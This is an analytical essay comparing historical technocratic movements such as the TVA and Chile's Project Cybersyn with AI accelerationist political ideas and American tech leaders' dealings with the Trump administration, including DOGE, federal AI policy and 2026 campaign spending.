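The first chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the engineer Arthur Morgan, wanted to improve residents' conduct as well as the river. According to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*, he favoured a law that would take land from farmers who failed to control erosion, and wanted the agency to discourage whiskey and chewing tobacco. David Lilienthal, a lawyer and fellow director, tended to equate such social planning with totalitarianism. He wanted local cooperatives and town-owned companies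 to distribute the agency's electricity.

Morgan could not impose his views because the law gave the three directors equal authority, and the other two regularly outvoted him. Private power companies challenged the agency in court. In February 1936 the Supreme Court upheld one of the agency's contracts by eight votes to one but left open a broader question about the government's power to run local electricity systems. In March 1938 Morgan publicly accused his colleagues of dishonesty. Roosevelt dismissed him that month, and Congress investigated the agency.

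These institutions did more to protect people's habits than their homes. Facing South (1995) reports that the TVA's reservoirs took 1.3 million acres and displaced 16,500 families. Army engineers had proposed a series of low dams for navigation and flood control, but Lilienthal favoured high dams, which would displace many more people and make the TVA the leading power company in the South. He admitted that planners who spent their days marking out areas on maps risked "a kind of Alexander-the-Great complex". Many of the people harmed had little political influence. Alabama and Mississippi, for example, kept nearly all their Black residents from voting.

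Lilienthal later described the TVA as grass-roots democracy. A writer in Asterisk calls this account propaganda, meant partly to keep cabinet departments from controlling the agency, and attributes the TVA's success to careful accounting, strict recruitment and central control of construction. *Power Plays*, a history of the agency's early conflicts, includes "ruthless domination" among the events that shaped it. In *Democratic Planning in Agricultural Policy*, Gilbert (1996) argues that a later programme, in which federal officials and counties planned together, went beyond the TVA's approach.

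The grass-roots story was partly true, because farmers did attend the cooperatives' meetings, sometimes in the thousands. The agency was also popular. A writer in the Virginia Quarterly Review reported that people throughout the valley had resisted Senator McKellar's attempts to give Congress more control over the agency's staff and finances. Many voters seem to have trusted the experts more than their senator, which makes it hard to equate democracy with legislative oversight.

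They were often right to do so in the early years. In 1942 the TVA's entomologists sent daily counts of mosquito larvae to its engineers, who adjusted the water level to kill the larvae without interrupting the power supply. But the agency remained confident even as it became less competent. In 1967 it began building the Tellico Dam, which submerged Native American graves and rural communities and was, according to Asterisk, economically unjustifiable. Scalawag's *It was down in the valley that's called Tennessee* (2026) reports that after a TVA coal-ash spill in 2008, trucks took the toxic ash to a landfill in Uniontown, Alabama, a majority-Black town.

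### Project Cybersyn

Chile's elected government tried something closer to the central planning that Howard Scott had imagined, though on a much smaller scale. The socialist Salvador Allende became president in 1970 and began to nationalise major industries while promising to preserve elections, civil liberties and the rule of law. The state soon owned more firms than its officials knew how to manage. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British expert in management cybernetics, which applies ideas about feedback and control to organisations.

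Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes the design of a system for monitoring production at nationalised firms. Researchers would choose a few production figures for each firm and work out their normal ranges. The firms would send these figures every day by telex, a network for sending typed messages, to the one mainframe computer available, where a program would compare them with earlier results. If a cement works that usually made 100 tonnes a day reported 80, then returned to 100 the next day, the program would treat the drop as a passing anomaly. If output stayed at 80 or kept falling, the program would flag a lasting change or the start of a trend for officials to look into. Officials would no longer have to read long monthly reports on factories that were running normally.

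Like American technocrats before him, Beer hoped that expert knowledge would guide policy in place of bureaucratic politics. He also wanted to balance central control with the independence of each part of an organisation, and later proposed that workers design the models of their own factories. Medina's 2006 article *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* examines how the system's structure reflected the government's socialist ideology.

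The network's first serious use was political. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike, hoping to stop the economy and, according to Medina, prepare the way for a coup. The government used the telex machines to find trucks, fuel and open roads, and Beer estimated that they carried 2,000 messages a day. This helped Allende survive the strike. But Flores concluded from it that the system could not cure inflation, bring back foreign credit or prevent a coup.

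Opposition critics called Cybersyn a new form of surveillance. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) similarly describes it as a way for "powerful men" to make decisions about production, labour and transport. The charge is partly fair, because although the system monitored factories rather than private lives, the government quickly turned it against its opponents during the strike. Mangu-Ward is less reliable on the operations room's location. She says soldiers found it in the presidential palace, but Medina found that Allende had asked to move it there and the move never happened.

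The coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before its builders had fully implemented it (Medina 2011, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*). Beer and Flores had depended on the state almost as heavily as Gastev did, but their sponsor had won an election and faced a hostile press, a legislature and strikes. The people who wanted to plan the economy by computer sided with the elected government, and its opponents set up the dictatorship.

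### After the bargain

A government that allies with experts because it needs them may drop them when the need passes. Mussolini dropped the champion of his expert groups after winning the 1924 election, and Hitler had little use for Gottfried Feder's attacks on finance once he wanted weapons from big industry. By then, neither leader needed the help these men had given in pursuing or consolidating power.

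The Soviet Union still depended on its engineers' skills when the arrests began, but it could manage without any particular engineer. When Stalin had Palchinsky shot, he lost one mining engineer and frightened thousands of others into silence. The shortage of engineers gave the profession some protection only from 1931, and that protection would weaken if machines could do the experts' work.

Experts did better when they had someone else to turn to, as Kishi did and Speer did not. Some of the party's moderates briefly protected Soviet specialists, but they soon lost the power to help. In February 1932 Nikolai Bukharin, who had once shared the engineers' caution about rapid industrialisation, reminded an audience of engineers that they must submit to the dictatorship of the proletariat and not aspire to technocracy.

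The conditions that lead a group into an alliance can also make it harder for the group to survive one. A group with no votes, money or other patron is eager for a sponsor, but has nothing to fall back on when the sponsor loses interest.

### The limits of the comparison

Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table's eight rows can cover at most eight of them. Three of the rows come from the Soviet Union and two from Germany. The cases are also not fully independent. Lenin's economic advisers borrowed from Rathenau and Moellendorff, and the Japanese army's planners borrowed from the Soviets.

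Most of these groups are also well known because they served a dictator, suffered under one or looked as if they might produce one. Historians are much less likely to have written about an engineering society that spent the 1930s advising an elected government on drainage. James Scott's book has a related gap. He drafted a chapter on the TVA, a major example of high modernism under an elected government, but cut it for length.

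Hindsight affects the entries as well. Italy in 1919 had a parliament, opposition newspapers, strong unions and a large Socialist party, and an observer at the time might have called its institutions strong. They look weak now because they failed. The column on the regime's need has a worse problem. The main evidence that a government needed a group is often the money or jobs it gave that group, so some of the close fit between need and alliance is circular. James Scott admits a similar bias in his own account. He calls it "grossly unfair" in one respect, because many early planners were fighting landlords and other entrenched interests over measures that improved people's lives.

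Historians disagree about whether Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany were the same kind of regime. Brose (1987), in *Generic Fascism Revisited*, recommends comparing them one theme at a time and starts with their leaders' attitudes to technology. A stricter test of the conditions in the table would also include obscure groups, describe each group as it was in a particular year, and leave the coding to someone who did not know what happened next.

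## Political ideas in AI accelerationism

Today's campaigners for faster AI development are usually called accelerationists. They disagree about government. Some want free markets under elected politicians, while others would replace the politicians with a chief executive whom citizens could not vote out. Nobody knows yet how these campaigners will end up politically, so we have to judge their writings without hindsight.

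### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The best-known text is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Andreessen, who co-founded the web-browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that economic growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He thinks only technology can sustain it, because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He wants markets to direct that growth because buyers and sellers know things no central planner could collect, an argument he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He expects AI and cheap energy to reinforce each other until physical goods cost as little as pencils and the world can support 50 billion people. Howard Scott also promised abundance, but he wanted to abolish the prices that Andreessen relies on.

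Andreessen adapted a three-sentence passage from Marinetti's 1909 manifesto. He introduces it as a paraphrase of "a manifesto of a different time and place", but it matches one English translation exactly, except that "Technology" replaces "Poetry". He also keeps some of Marinetti's tone, writing of conquerors, apex predators and "Technological Supermen". But he leaves out the praise of war, and his main moral defence of markets is that they give peaceful work to people who would otherwise raise armies.

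Andreessen ends his manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints". Most are economists, inventors and writers on progress, and one, John Galt, is a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Marinetti is on the list, as are Nick Land, a philosopher who rejects democracy, and Beff Jezos, a founder of effective accelerationism. Andreessen is recommending the work of the people he lists, but he can hardly agree with all of them, since they include both the socialist Bertrand Russell and the anti-socialist Ludwig von Mises.

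Andreessen explicitly names authoritarianism, statism and central planning as enemies, along with monopolies and unaccountable experts, and he wants liberal democracies to be stronger than their autocratic rivals. He also describes "tech ethics", "risk management" and concern about existential risk as parts of a six-decade campaign against technology.

Marc Andreessen denies that his manifesto is political or utopian, but *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) argues that it is both. Meyer is plainly right that it is political, since Andreessen takes positions on nuclear power, regulation and a universal basic income, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals". Whether it is utopian is less clear. Andreessen follows the economist Thomas Sowell in taking people as they are and expecting change only at the margin,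 but he also believes that more technology can solve every material problem, which would be far more than a marginal change.

An elected parliament that votes to slow AI down would be the hardest case for Andreessen. He writes that any slowdown will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to resist such a vote, and Andreessen does not say whether they should limit themselves to lobbying and voting in the next election.

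### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, tries to base its case for faster technological development on physics. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement's announcement to a May 2022 tweet by Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, who founded the computing company Extropic. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the reasoning in short points in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

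Jezos and bayeslord begin with the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of the energy flowing through it. The hypothesis builds on equations that compare the likelihood of a process with that of its reverse. The ratio grows exponentially with the energy that the process wastes as heat. A process that wastes as much energy as the typical heat energy of a single molecule is about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and one that wastes ten times as much is about 22,000 times as likely. Jezos and bayeslord infer that futures in which matter captures more energy are more likely. They treat life, intelligence, companies and states as examples of this. They regard capitalism itself as a form of intelligence, because competition moves resources to the organisations that use them best.

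Jezos and bayeslord also draw on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. For example, if two firms start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other does not grow, their combined size grows by 5 per cent in the first year. It grows by 5.24 per cent in the second, because the growing firm now makes up more of the total. If both firms grew by 5 per cent a year, their combined growth would stay at 5 per cent. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that heavy regulation slows progress by making organisations more alike. They also argue that central planners use crude models of society and receive distorted information, and that the whole system fails if the people at the top are corrupt.

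The physics supports much less than this. The equations explain why some processes are hard to reverse, but they cannot be used to rank all possible futures. A forest fire also turns a lot of stored energy into heat, without being intelligent. Fisher's theorem has a similar limit when applied to an economy, because growth is not the same as benefit. A firm that grows by selling an addictive drug raises the average as much as one that grows by curing a disease.

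Jezos and bayeslord move from describing what tends to happen to prescribing what people should do when they say they aim to follow the "will of the universe". The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a description alone cannot tell people what they should do. The missing premise is that whatever the universe makes likely is good. A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients for younger organisms. It is also unclear why anyone would need to campaign for acceleration if it is inevitable, and if it is not, people need some other reason to want it.

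In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a defender of Jezos offers a better version of his argument. In this version, Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would be worse, so he does not welcome an AI that kills everyone. The real disagreement, according to this defender, is over whether markets steer AI towards good outcomes. This version supplies the missing value judgment but makes the physics unnecessary. The markets also might not serve humans, because markets respond to whoever can pay, and Jezos and bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

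They never discuss elections. They reject central control because they think it works badly, and do not claim that citizens have a right to choose their rulers. If a dictator left markets alone, they could still object that one person is easily corrupted, but their reasoning gives them no grounds to object that he was unelected.

### Neoreaction

Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007, objects to democracy itself. *Neo-reactionary Futurism* (Sudbrack, 2026) explains that Yarvin believes universities and journalists form a ruling class, the "cathedral", which shapes public opinion and punishes dissent. He would replace democracy with "neocameralism", in which a sovereign chief executive runs the state as a company and tries to maximise its long-term value for shareholders. Residents would have no reason to take part in politics.

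Residents of Yarvin's company-run state would be like customers. If taxes rose or the streets became dangerous, they could move to a competing state. The shares would then lose value, and the shareholders would replace the chief executive. This works only if residents can leave, another state will admit them, and shareholders can dismiss a chief executive who commands an army. In an ordinary company, outside courts and police enforce the shareholders' decisions, but a sovereign company has no such authority above it. Yarvin saw this difficulty and proposed cryptographic locks that would let shareholders disable the army's weapons, but the state would then depend on whoever built the locks.

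Nick Land, a British philosopher, combined Yarvin's politics with accelerationism in his 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment". By Sudbrack's account, Land sees democracy as a system in which politicians buy votes to gain temporary power, which they use for themselves. He thinks progress needs competition and a way to eliminate failures. In his view, democratic and egalitarian institutions get in the way of this, and a pro-market authoritarian government would not. But elections are themselves a way to remove failed governments, and Land would give them up without an equally reliable way to remove a bad ruler.

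According to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, people in Silicon Valley see Land as an almost mythic figure. Andreessen credits him with the phrase "techno-capital machine", and Jezos and bayeslord credit him with treating capitalism as a form of intelligence. These ideas come from Land's theory of capitalism, not his case against voting. Andreessen also gives the phrase a much friendlier meaning. Land expects technology and capital to escape human control, whereas Andreessen insists that "All the machines work for us". According to a profile in The New World, Land would firmly deny being an optimist.

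### The network state

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former partner at Andreessen's firm, would leave existing democracies in place and build alternatives to them. His 2022 book *The Network State* proposes starting with an online community that has a common purpose. Its members would learn to act together, build an economy on cryptocurrency and buy land in different countries. They would publish a verified count of their people, income and property, and finally ask existing states for diplomatic recognition.

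Members join by choice, which gives the founder a better claim to authority than Yarvin's chief executive would have over people who already lived in his territory. Children born into the community, however, will not have chosen it. Anyone who dislikes the rules can leave, which is easy when the community is a website but much harder for someone who has moved a family to its territory and put their savings into its currency.

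The last step would also give the community a reason to look for a sponsor, because it needs recognition from an existing government and probably exemptions from that government's laws. A dictator could grant these faster than a parliament, which would have to debate them.

Like Howard Scott, Srinivasan expects part of the present order to end. He described decentralised finance, which replaces banks with shared software, as "what takes over after the current financial system" in *Vitalik on the return of Ethereum*, an episode of The Network State Podcast. He still promotes the network state, including on an a16z podcast about supply chains and alliances between countries. Jezos and bayeslord like the idea because small states competing for members would try out many kinds of government.

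| Writer | Position on elected government | What he or they want |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Supports liberal democracies; opposes much regulation | Freer markets |
| Jezos and bayeslord | Do not discuss elections; oppose central control | Competition among companies and forms of government |
| Srinivasan | Would leave it | New states that people join by choice |
| Yarvin | Rejects it | A state run as a company |
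| Land | Rejects it | An authoritarian government that favours markets |

### What AI executives write

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines writing by people who run or finance the AI industry. It defines the doctrine as an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve complex social problems. In March 2025 Pérez-Urbina identified 19 powerful people, mostly heads of leading AI companies and partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and found 32 articles, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. The final sample had 14 of these texts, two each by Andreessen, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Elon Musk was among the 19 but had published nothing eligible.

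Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that supported or opposed the doctrine, counted them per thousand words and gave the more forceful kinds double weight. For example, a 2,000-word essay might have six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress, which count double, and four that put efficiency first, which count once. That is three and two per thousand words, so they score 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 points. If dismissals of criticism and similar replies add two points, the essay has ten in favour. With five points against, its overall score is 10 − 5 = 5. A second score measures balance by dividing the smaller side's points by the total for both sides, which here gives 5/15, or a third.

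On average, the texts leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but their scores varied widely. Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" and both of Andreessen's texts scored strongly in favour, whereas Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly against. In ten texts, the author promised an almost utopian future and claimed that technology drives progress. In 13 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or proposed a technical solution. Only Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no risks. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one.

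Some of these results depend heavily on the coding. A technical solution counts towards the doctrine at double weight, so an engineer who proposes a better test for a dangerous fault raises the score even if the test works. A correct rebuttal of a mistaken criticism also raises it. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that, with only two texts per author, a change may simply reflect a different audience. Pichai's two texts, for example, are a 2020 newspaper article calling for regulation and a 2025 post about a summit on AI. Of the 19 people, 18 did not sign a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. Pérez-Urbina takes this as a sign of disagreement with the concern for safety, but a person can worry about safety and still think a pause is a bad idea.

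More importantly, the scores do not measure attitudes to democracy. An executive can trust technology far too much and still accept losing a vote. Pérez-Urbina includes e/acc among the doctrine's expressions but did not set out to trace who influenced whom. The study therefore finds a resemblance in how some executives write about progress, but also enough disagreement among them to rule out a single Silicon Valley ideology.

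### "Neo-reactionary futurism"

Sudbrack goes further, arguing that radical techno-utopians and the far right are converging on a "neo-reactionary futurism". Far-right politicians win votes by promising to restore a lost past, but once in office they need a plan for a high-technology economy. Radical techno-utopians have such a plan, and they see democratic and egalitarian institutions as obstacles to it. The two groups can therefore agree on authoritarian rule and on producerism, the belief that productive people deserve their wealth and that others live off them. Guillaume Faye, a French far-right writer, came to this combination from politics, joining advanced technology to ethnic identity and archaic customs, while Land and Yarvin came to it from technology.

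Sudbrack presents Italian Futurism and German reactionary modernism as earlier examples, but describes the Futurists' break with Mussolini without mentioning Marinetti's return. More usefully, Sudbrack notes that the interwar ideas were closely tied to the state, whereas their present equivalents are based in large international companies, which would survive an election defeat. These companies have an independent base that most of the interwar groups lacked, so they could bargain harder with a government and break with it more easily.

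Sudbrack picked Faye, Land and Yarvin because they already combined technology with right-wing politics, so the article shows that the combination exists but not how common it is among people who build AI. Sudbrack also says that the Dark Enlightenment directly influences the industry, but does not test this and mostly finds resemblances between the two. Investors have good commercial reasons to oppose regulation even if they have never heard of Land, so their opposition is not evidence of his influence. The case would be stronger if a particular decision, such as an investment or a draft law, could be traced to these writings.

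### Open models, markets and tyranny

Accelerationists answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the main danger is a government or company that controls AI alone, and that strict rules make this more likely by driving out smaller competitors. They think the best protection is to have many developers in a free market and models that anyone can download. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher outside the e/acc movement, defended open models in a speech at the United Nations in 2026. *On the importance of Open Source AI (2026)* reproduces the speech and endorses his view that fears about AI are overblown and probably serve to bring in regulation that would destroy open alternatives. Notes from the Millerman School quote his earlier remark that people need diverse AI assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. The notes also quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI,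 who predicted in 2023 that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise".

Open models offer protection against censorship. If a government forces a company to make its model refuse certain questions, people who already have a copy of an open model can keep using it, inspect it, or change it. But the police can download the same model. A police force that once needed thousands of clerks to read letters could use software instead, and would probably have many more computers than the dissidents.

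*All Watched Over (2026)* compares current AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which were also large and expensive. People who wanted computing to be liberating had to build small, cheap machines, and that effort led to the Apple II. A downloaded model is of little use to someone who cannot afford to run it, and training its successor costs far more. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has long argued that "open" AI still depends on a few companies' resources, and she returned to the subject in a 2026 interview for the AI Now Institute. More encouragingly for the accelerationists, open systems are catching up with closed ones faster than many people expected, according to *Web Summit Vancouver 2026 (2026)*.

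Andreessen's claim that markets prevent monopolies is harder to defend. On the podcast The Blockchain Socialist, Nick Srnicek, who studies digital platforms, says the argument that every major new technology weakens the dominant companies is "plain wrong" about AI, because of the advantages the largest firms already have. The market shares that Pérez-Urbina cites for early 2025 give some support to both sides. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had 73 per cent of the market for generative AI models, while the newcomers OpenAI and Anthropic had 13 per cent, but OpenAI had developed much of what Microsoft sold.

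Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, favours what he calls d/acc, which also aims at decentralisation but would develop AI more carefully. He and Verdon debated the two positions in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, from a16z crypto, summarises Buterin's worry as the concentration of power and loss of control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he explained that exponential growth keeps the ratio of power between competitors the same, but faster-than-exponential growth increases the leader's advantage.

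Suppose two developers have capabilities of 10 and 8. If both double every year, they reach 80 and 64 after three years, and the leader is still 25 per cent ahead. If each instead grows by 10 per cent a year for every unit of capability it has, the first starts by growing 100 per cent a year and the second 80 per cent. After three years they reach 420 and about 159, so the leader has more than two and a half times as much. Telling both to go faster would not close that gap. Open models could close it if the leader released its work early enough for the other to copy, but a leader who wanted power would have good reason not to.

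Decentralised designs have also failed to keep governments out. In *Intelligence wants to be free*, Christian Catalini recalls working on Libra, the digital currency that Facebook announced in 2019. He now calls the team's ideas about decentralisation naive, because regulators knew exactly which companies to pressure and defeated the project anyway. The largest AI developers are just as easy to find, since nobody can hide a data centre. If a government pressures them, they will need a court willing to rule against it.

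## American technology leaders and the Trump administration

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz followed within days. They objected to the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI, and to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. The Week's *Tech oligarchs* (2026) puts Musk's 2024 donations to Trump and other Republicans at $288 million or more.

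Most other technology executives waited for the election result. Meta, Amazon and OpenAI's Sam Altman then each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. According to *Palantir-miljardären* (Andersson, 2026), Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, gave $1 million to the inaugural committee and another $1 million to MAGA Inc., a group that campaigns for Trump.

People disagree about whether such support amounts to an alliance with a would-be authoritarian regime, because they disagree about Trump. His critics cite his attempt to overturn the 2020 election, his dismissals of officials and his treatment of opponents. But he returned to office by winning a free election, and opposition parties, newspapers and courts continued to function. The period is evidence of how technology leaders treat a powerful president whom many people call authoritarian, but not of how they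 would treat an established dictator.

### DOGE

Musk received a government office as well as access. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, by renaming a White House technology office and attaching a temporary organisation to it. He also ordered agencies to set up DOGE teams and consult them about contracts, grants and property. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) recounts that Musk's co-leader, Vivek Ramaswamy, left almost at once.

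Agency heads formally still made the decisions, and in February 2025 a White House official told a court that Musk had no authority to make any himself. But his staff gained access to payment and personnel systems, pressed agencies to cancel contracts and helped to close USAID, the foreign aid agency. Bogardus and Waldman describe career officials who didn't know who was in charge.

DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, about a tenth of the $2 trillion once promised and about 3 per cent of one year's federal budget. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked the $110 billion in savings that DOGE had itemised on its website. According to GAO's *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026), DOGE did not use its own stated method for most of the contract savings. It gave too little information for auditors to verify the method for 96 per cent of the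 grant savings. It also overstated the savings from ending leases by more than $80 million, and 108 of the 264 leases on its list were already set to end when DOGE began.

In one entry, DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for computer services at military hospitals and clinics. DOGE had marked the contract for termination, but nobody ended or reduced it, so there were no savings. GAO found potential savings in other contracts. DOGE did not answer the auditors' questions, and there is still no reliable total for its savings.

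The White House says that Trump had a mandate to cut waste and has made significant progress. Voters did know that he planned to cut spending. But Elizabeth Linos, a professor of public management at Harvard, told Bogardus and Waldman that agencies had lost capacity and that waiting times, if anything, were rising.

Judges ruled both for and against DOGE. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let its staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In May 2026 a federal judge found its mass termination of grants unlawful and said that DOGE had "blatantly used" race and gender to choose them. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) adds that staff had described using ChatGPT and keywords related to diversity programmes to make cuts. In September another judge dismissed a suit over access to Treasury payments. Moore's *One of the Original DOGE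 Court Battles Just Ended* (2026) reports that DOGE had ended by then and that the claims lacked evidence that it had withheld payments.

It remains unresolved whether Musk exercised the powers of a senior official without the appointment that the Constitution requires, as the plaintiffs in the USAID case argue. Democracy Defenders Fund, a group that litigates against the administration, reports in *Judge Clears Way for Musk Deposition Over Dismantling of USAID* (2026) that a judge cleared the way for lawyers to question him under oath.

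Some of these victories came too late to change much. In October 2026 a judge ruled that the government's personnel office had broken the law by giving DOGE sensitive data about federal employees. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs were still trying to have any remaining copies deleted. Musk had left in May 2025 after clashing with officials. Williams (2026) reports in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* that DOGE had in effect shut down by the end of that year. It formally expired on 4 July 2026. The budget director told Congress that he had no plans for a closing report.

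### DOGE and the technocracy movement

In *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk*, the historian Jill Lepore (2025) argues that much of what Musk attempted at DOGE appears in the manuals of the technocracy movement, to which his grandfather Joshua Haldeman belonged. Some of the parallels are much closer than others.

| Point | Technocracy movement | Musk and DOGE | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
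| Who should run things | Engineers in place of politicians and officials | Technology workers sent into agencies by an elected president | Partial |
| Government services | Merge overlapping agencies, abolish most courts | Close agencies, cut staff | Fairly close |
| Industry | Directors would plan all production | Owners stay in charge | Opposite |
| Money | Abolish it and give everyone an equal income | Save taxpayers' money | Opposite |
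| Route to power | No plan; refused to run candidates | Large donations, then a presidential appointment | Opposite |
| Territory | Merge Canada and Mexico with the United States | Trump has talked of annexing Canada; DOGE had no part in it | Weak |
| Numbers for names | Some members used them | Musk named a son X Æ A-12 | Trivial |

Lepore's best evidence concerns government services. Howard Scott's followers said they could run the post, the highways and the coast guard more efficiently and do without 90 per cent of the courts. Musk's staff shared their confidence that clever outsiders would quickly find waste that officials had missed. But Scott wanted to shrink the old government to build a much larger one, which would plan all production on the continent, from shoes to streetcars. He also wanted to abolish the price system, under which Musk has built his fortune.

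Lepore also quotes Haldeman's call for a "watchdog financial agency", which sounds like DOGE. But he wrote it in South Africa, at least a decade after leaving the movement, so it reflects his own views and is weak evidence about technocracy.

She writes that Musk, unlike his forefathers, has a theory of how to get power. Her explanation of the movement's collapse is less convincing. She attributes it mainly to the success of Roosevelt's New Deal, but William Akin, whose history of the movement she calls definitive, rejects that explanation. If Akin is right that the movement failed because it had no political strategy, Musk's willingness to spend money on elections matters more than any idea he might have inherited.

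DOGE was also less technocratic than the agencies it cut. Scott's draughtsmen spent months charting a century of industrial output, whereas DOGE's staff chose some grants to cancel by keyword, and the government lost many people who understood the programmes. Scott and DOGE may have been most alike in their habit of announcing impressive numbers that outsiders could not check, a similarity Lepore does not mention.

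### Federal AI policy and contracts

The industry gained more from Trump's AI policy than from DOGE. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety, and he made the investor David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Several companies then wanted Congress to ban states from passing their own AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill.

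In December 2025 Trump tried again, this time without Congress, by signing Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* attributes the order to Sacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that state lawmakers had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and that the White House followed the order in March 2026 with a policy framework also aimed at overriding state rules. The companies reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, and that small firms would struggle most. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still needed Congress.

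The technology leaders also lacked public support. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a poll in which 26 per cent of voters felt positive about AI and 46 per cent negative. Some of the opposition came from Trump's own side. According to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026), Amy Kremer, who helped to organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, became one of the most prominent conservative opponents.

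Federal contracts tied the companies to the government more directly. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The following month the Army combined its Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The government may spend much less than these maximums. Palantir and SpaceX had also held large contracts under Biden, so the sums are not simply a reward for supporting Trump.

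### Palantir's political programme

Karp defends working for the state more openly than most executives. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley grew out of military research and then wasted its engineers on shopping, advertising and photo-sharing. They want software companies to return to national defence because they expect AI weapons to decide future conflicts and doubt that America's rivals will refrain from building them.

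The company has also campaigned for this view. In April 2025 it put up posters at elite universities announcing a "moment of reckoning" for the West (Toscano 2026, *Capitalising on Catastrophe*). A year later it posted on X a 22-point manifesto that described some cultures as dysfunctional and regressive. Critics called the manifesto pure techno-fascism, according to *Palantir-chefen*, a report in the Swedish left-wing newspaper Flamman.

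Part of Karp's argument is strong. A democracy has to buy its defence software from somebody, and elected officials have a better claim than a chief executive to decide how to use it. This gives engineers a reason to serve a lawful government, but it does not settle what they should do when judges find that the government has broken the law. Palantir faced this question in practice. *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords* (Tangermann, 2026) points out that the company helped DOGE and supplied surveillance technology to the immigration police.

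Unlike Japan's wartime planners, Karp wants industry and the state to work together while the owners stay in charge.

### Campaign money in 2026

Musk quarrelled with Trump over a budget bill in June 2025, and Trump threatened to cancel contracts held by Musk's companies, but the two later made up. Musk spent $446 million on the November 2026 midterm elections, again supporting Republicans. That was sixteen times the $27.9 million spent by the industry's AI campaign groups, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

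The main industry group, Leading the Future, wanted a single federal AI law in place of state rules and had separate branches for Democratic and Republican candidates. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. Groups that favoured stricter regulation spent more, at $44.4 million. They had some industry money too, as Anthropic had given one of them $20 million in February.

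The industry did badly. Gage reports that voters went against it in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and that all eleven candidates targeted by two anti-industry groups lost. The candidates' defeats are weaker evidence, because in a landslide a group can look effective by opposing people who would have lost anyway.

### After the Democratic victory

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races. In an NBC exit poll, however, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both could be true, since people may care about an issue without it changing their vote. Hashim expects a strong AI law early in 2027, although Trump would have to sign it.

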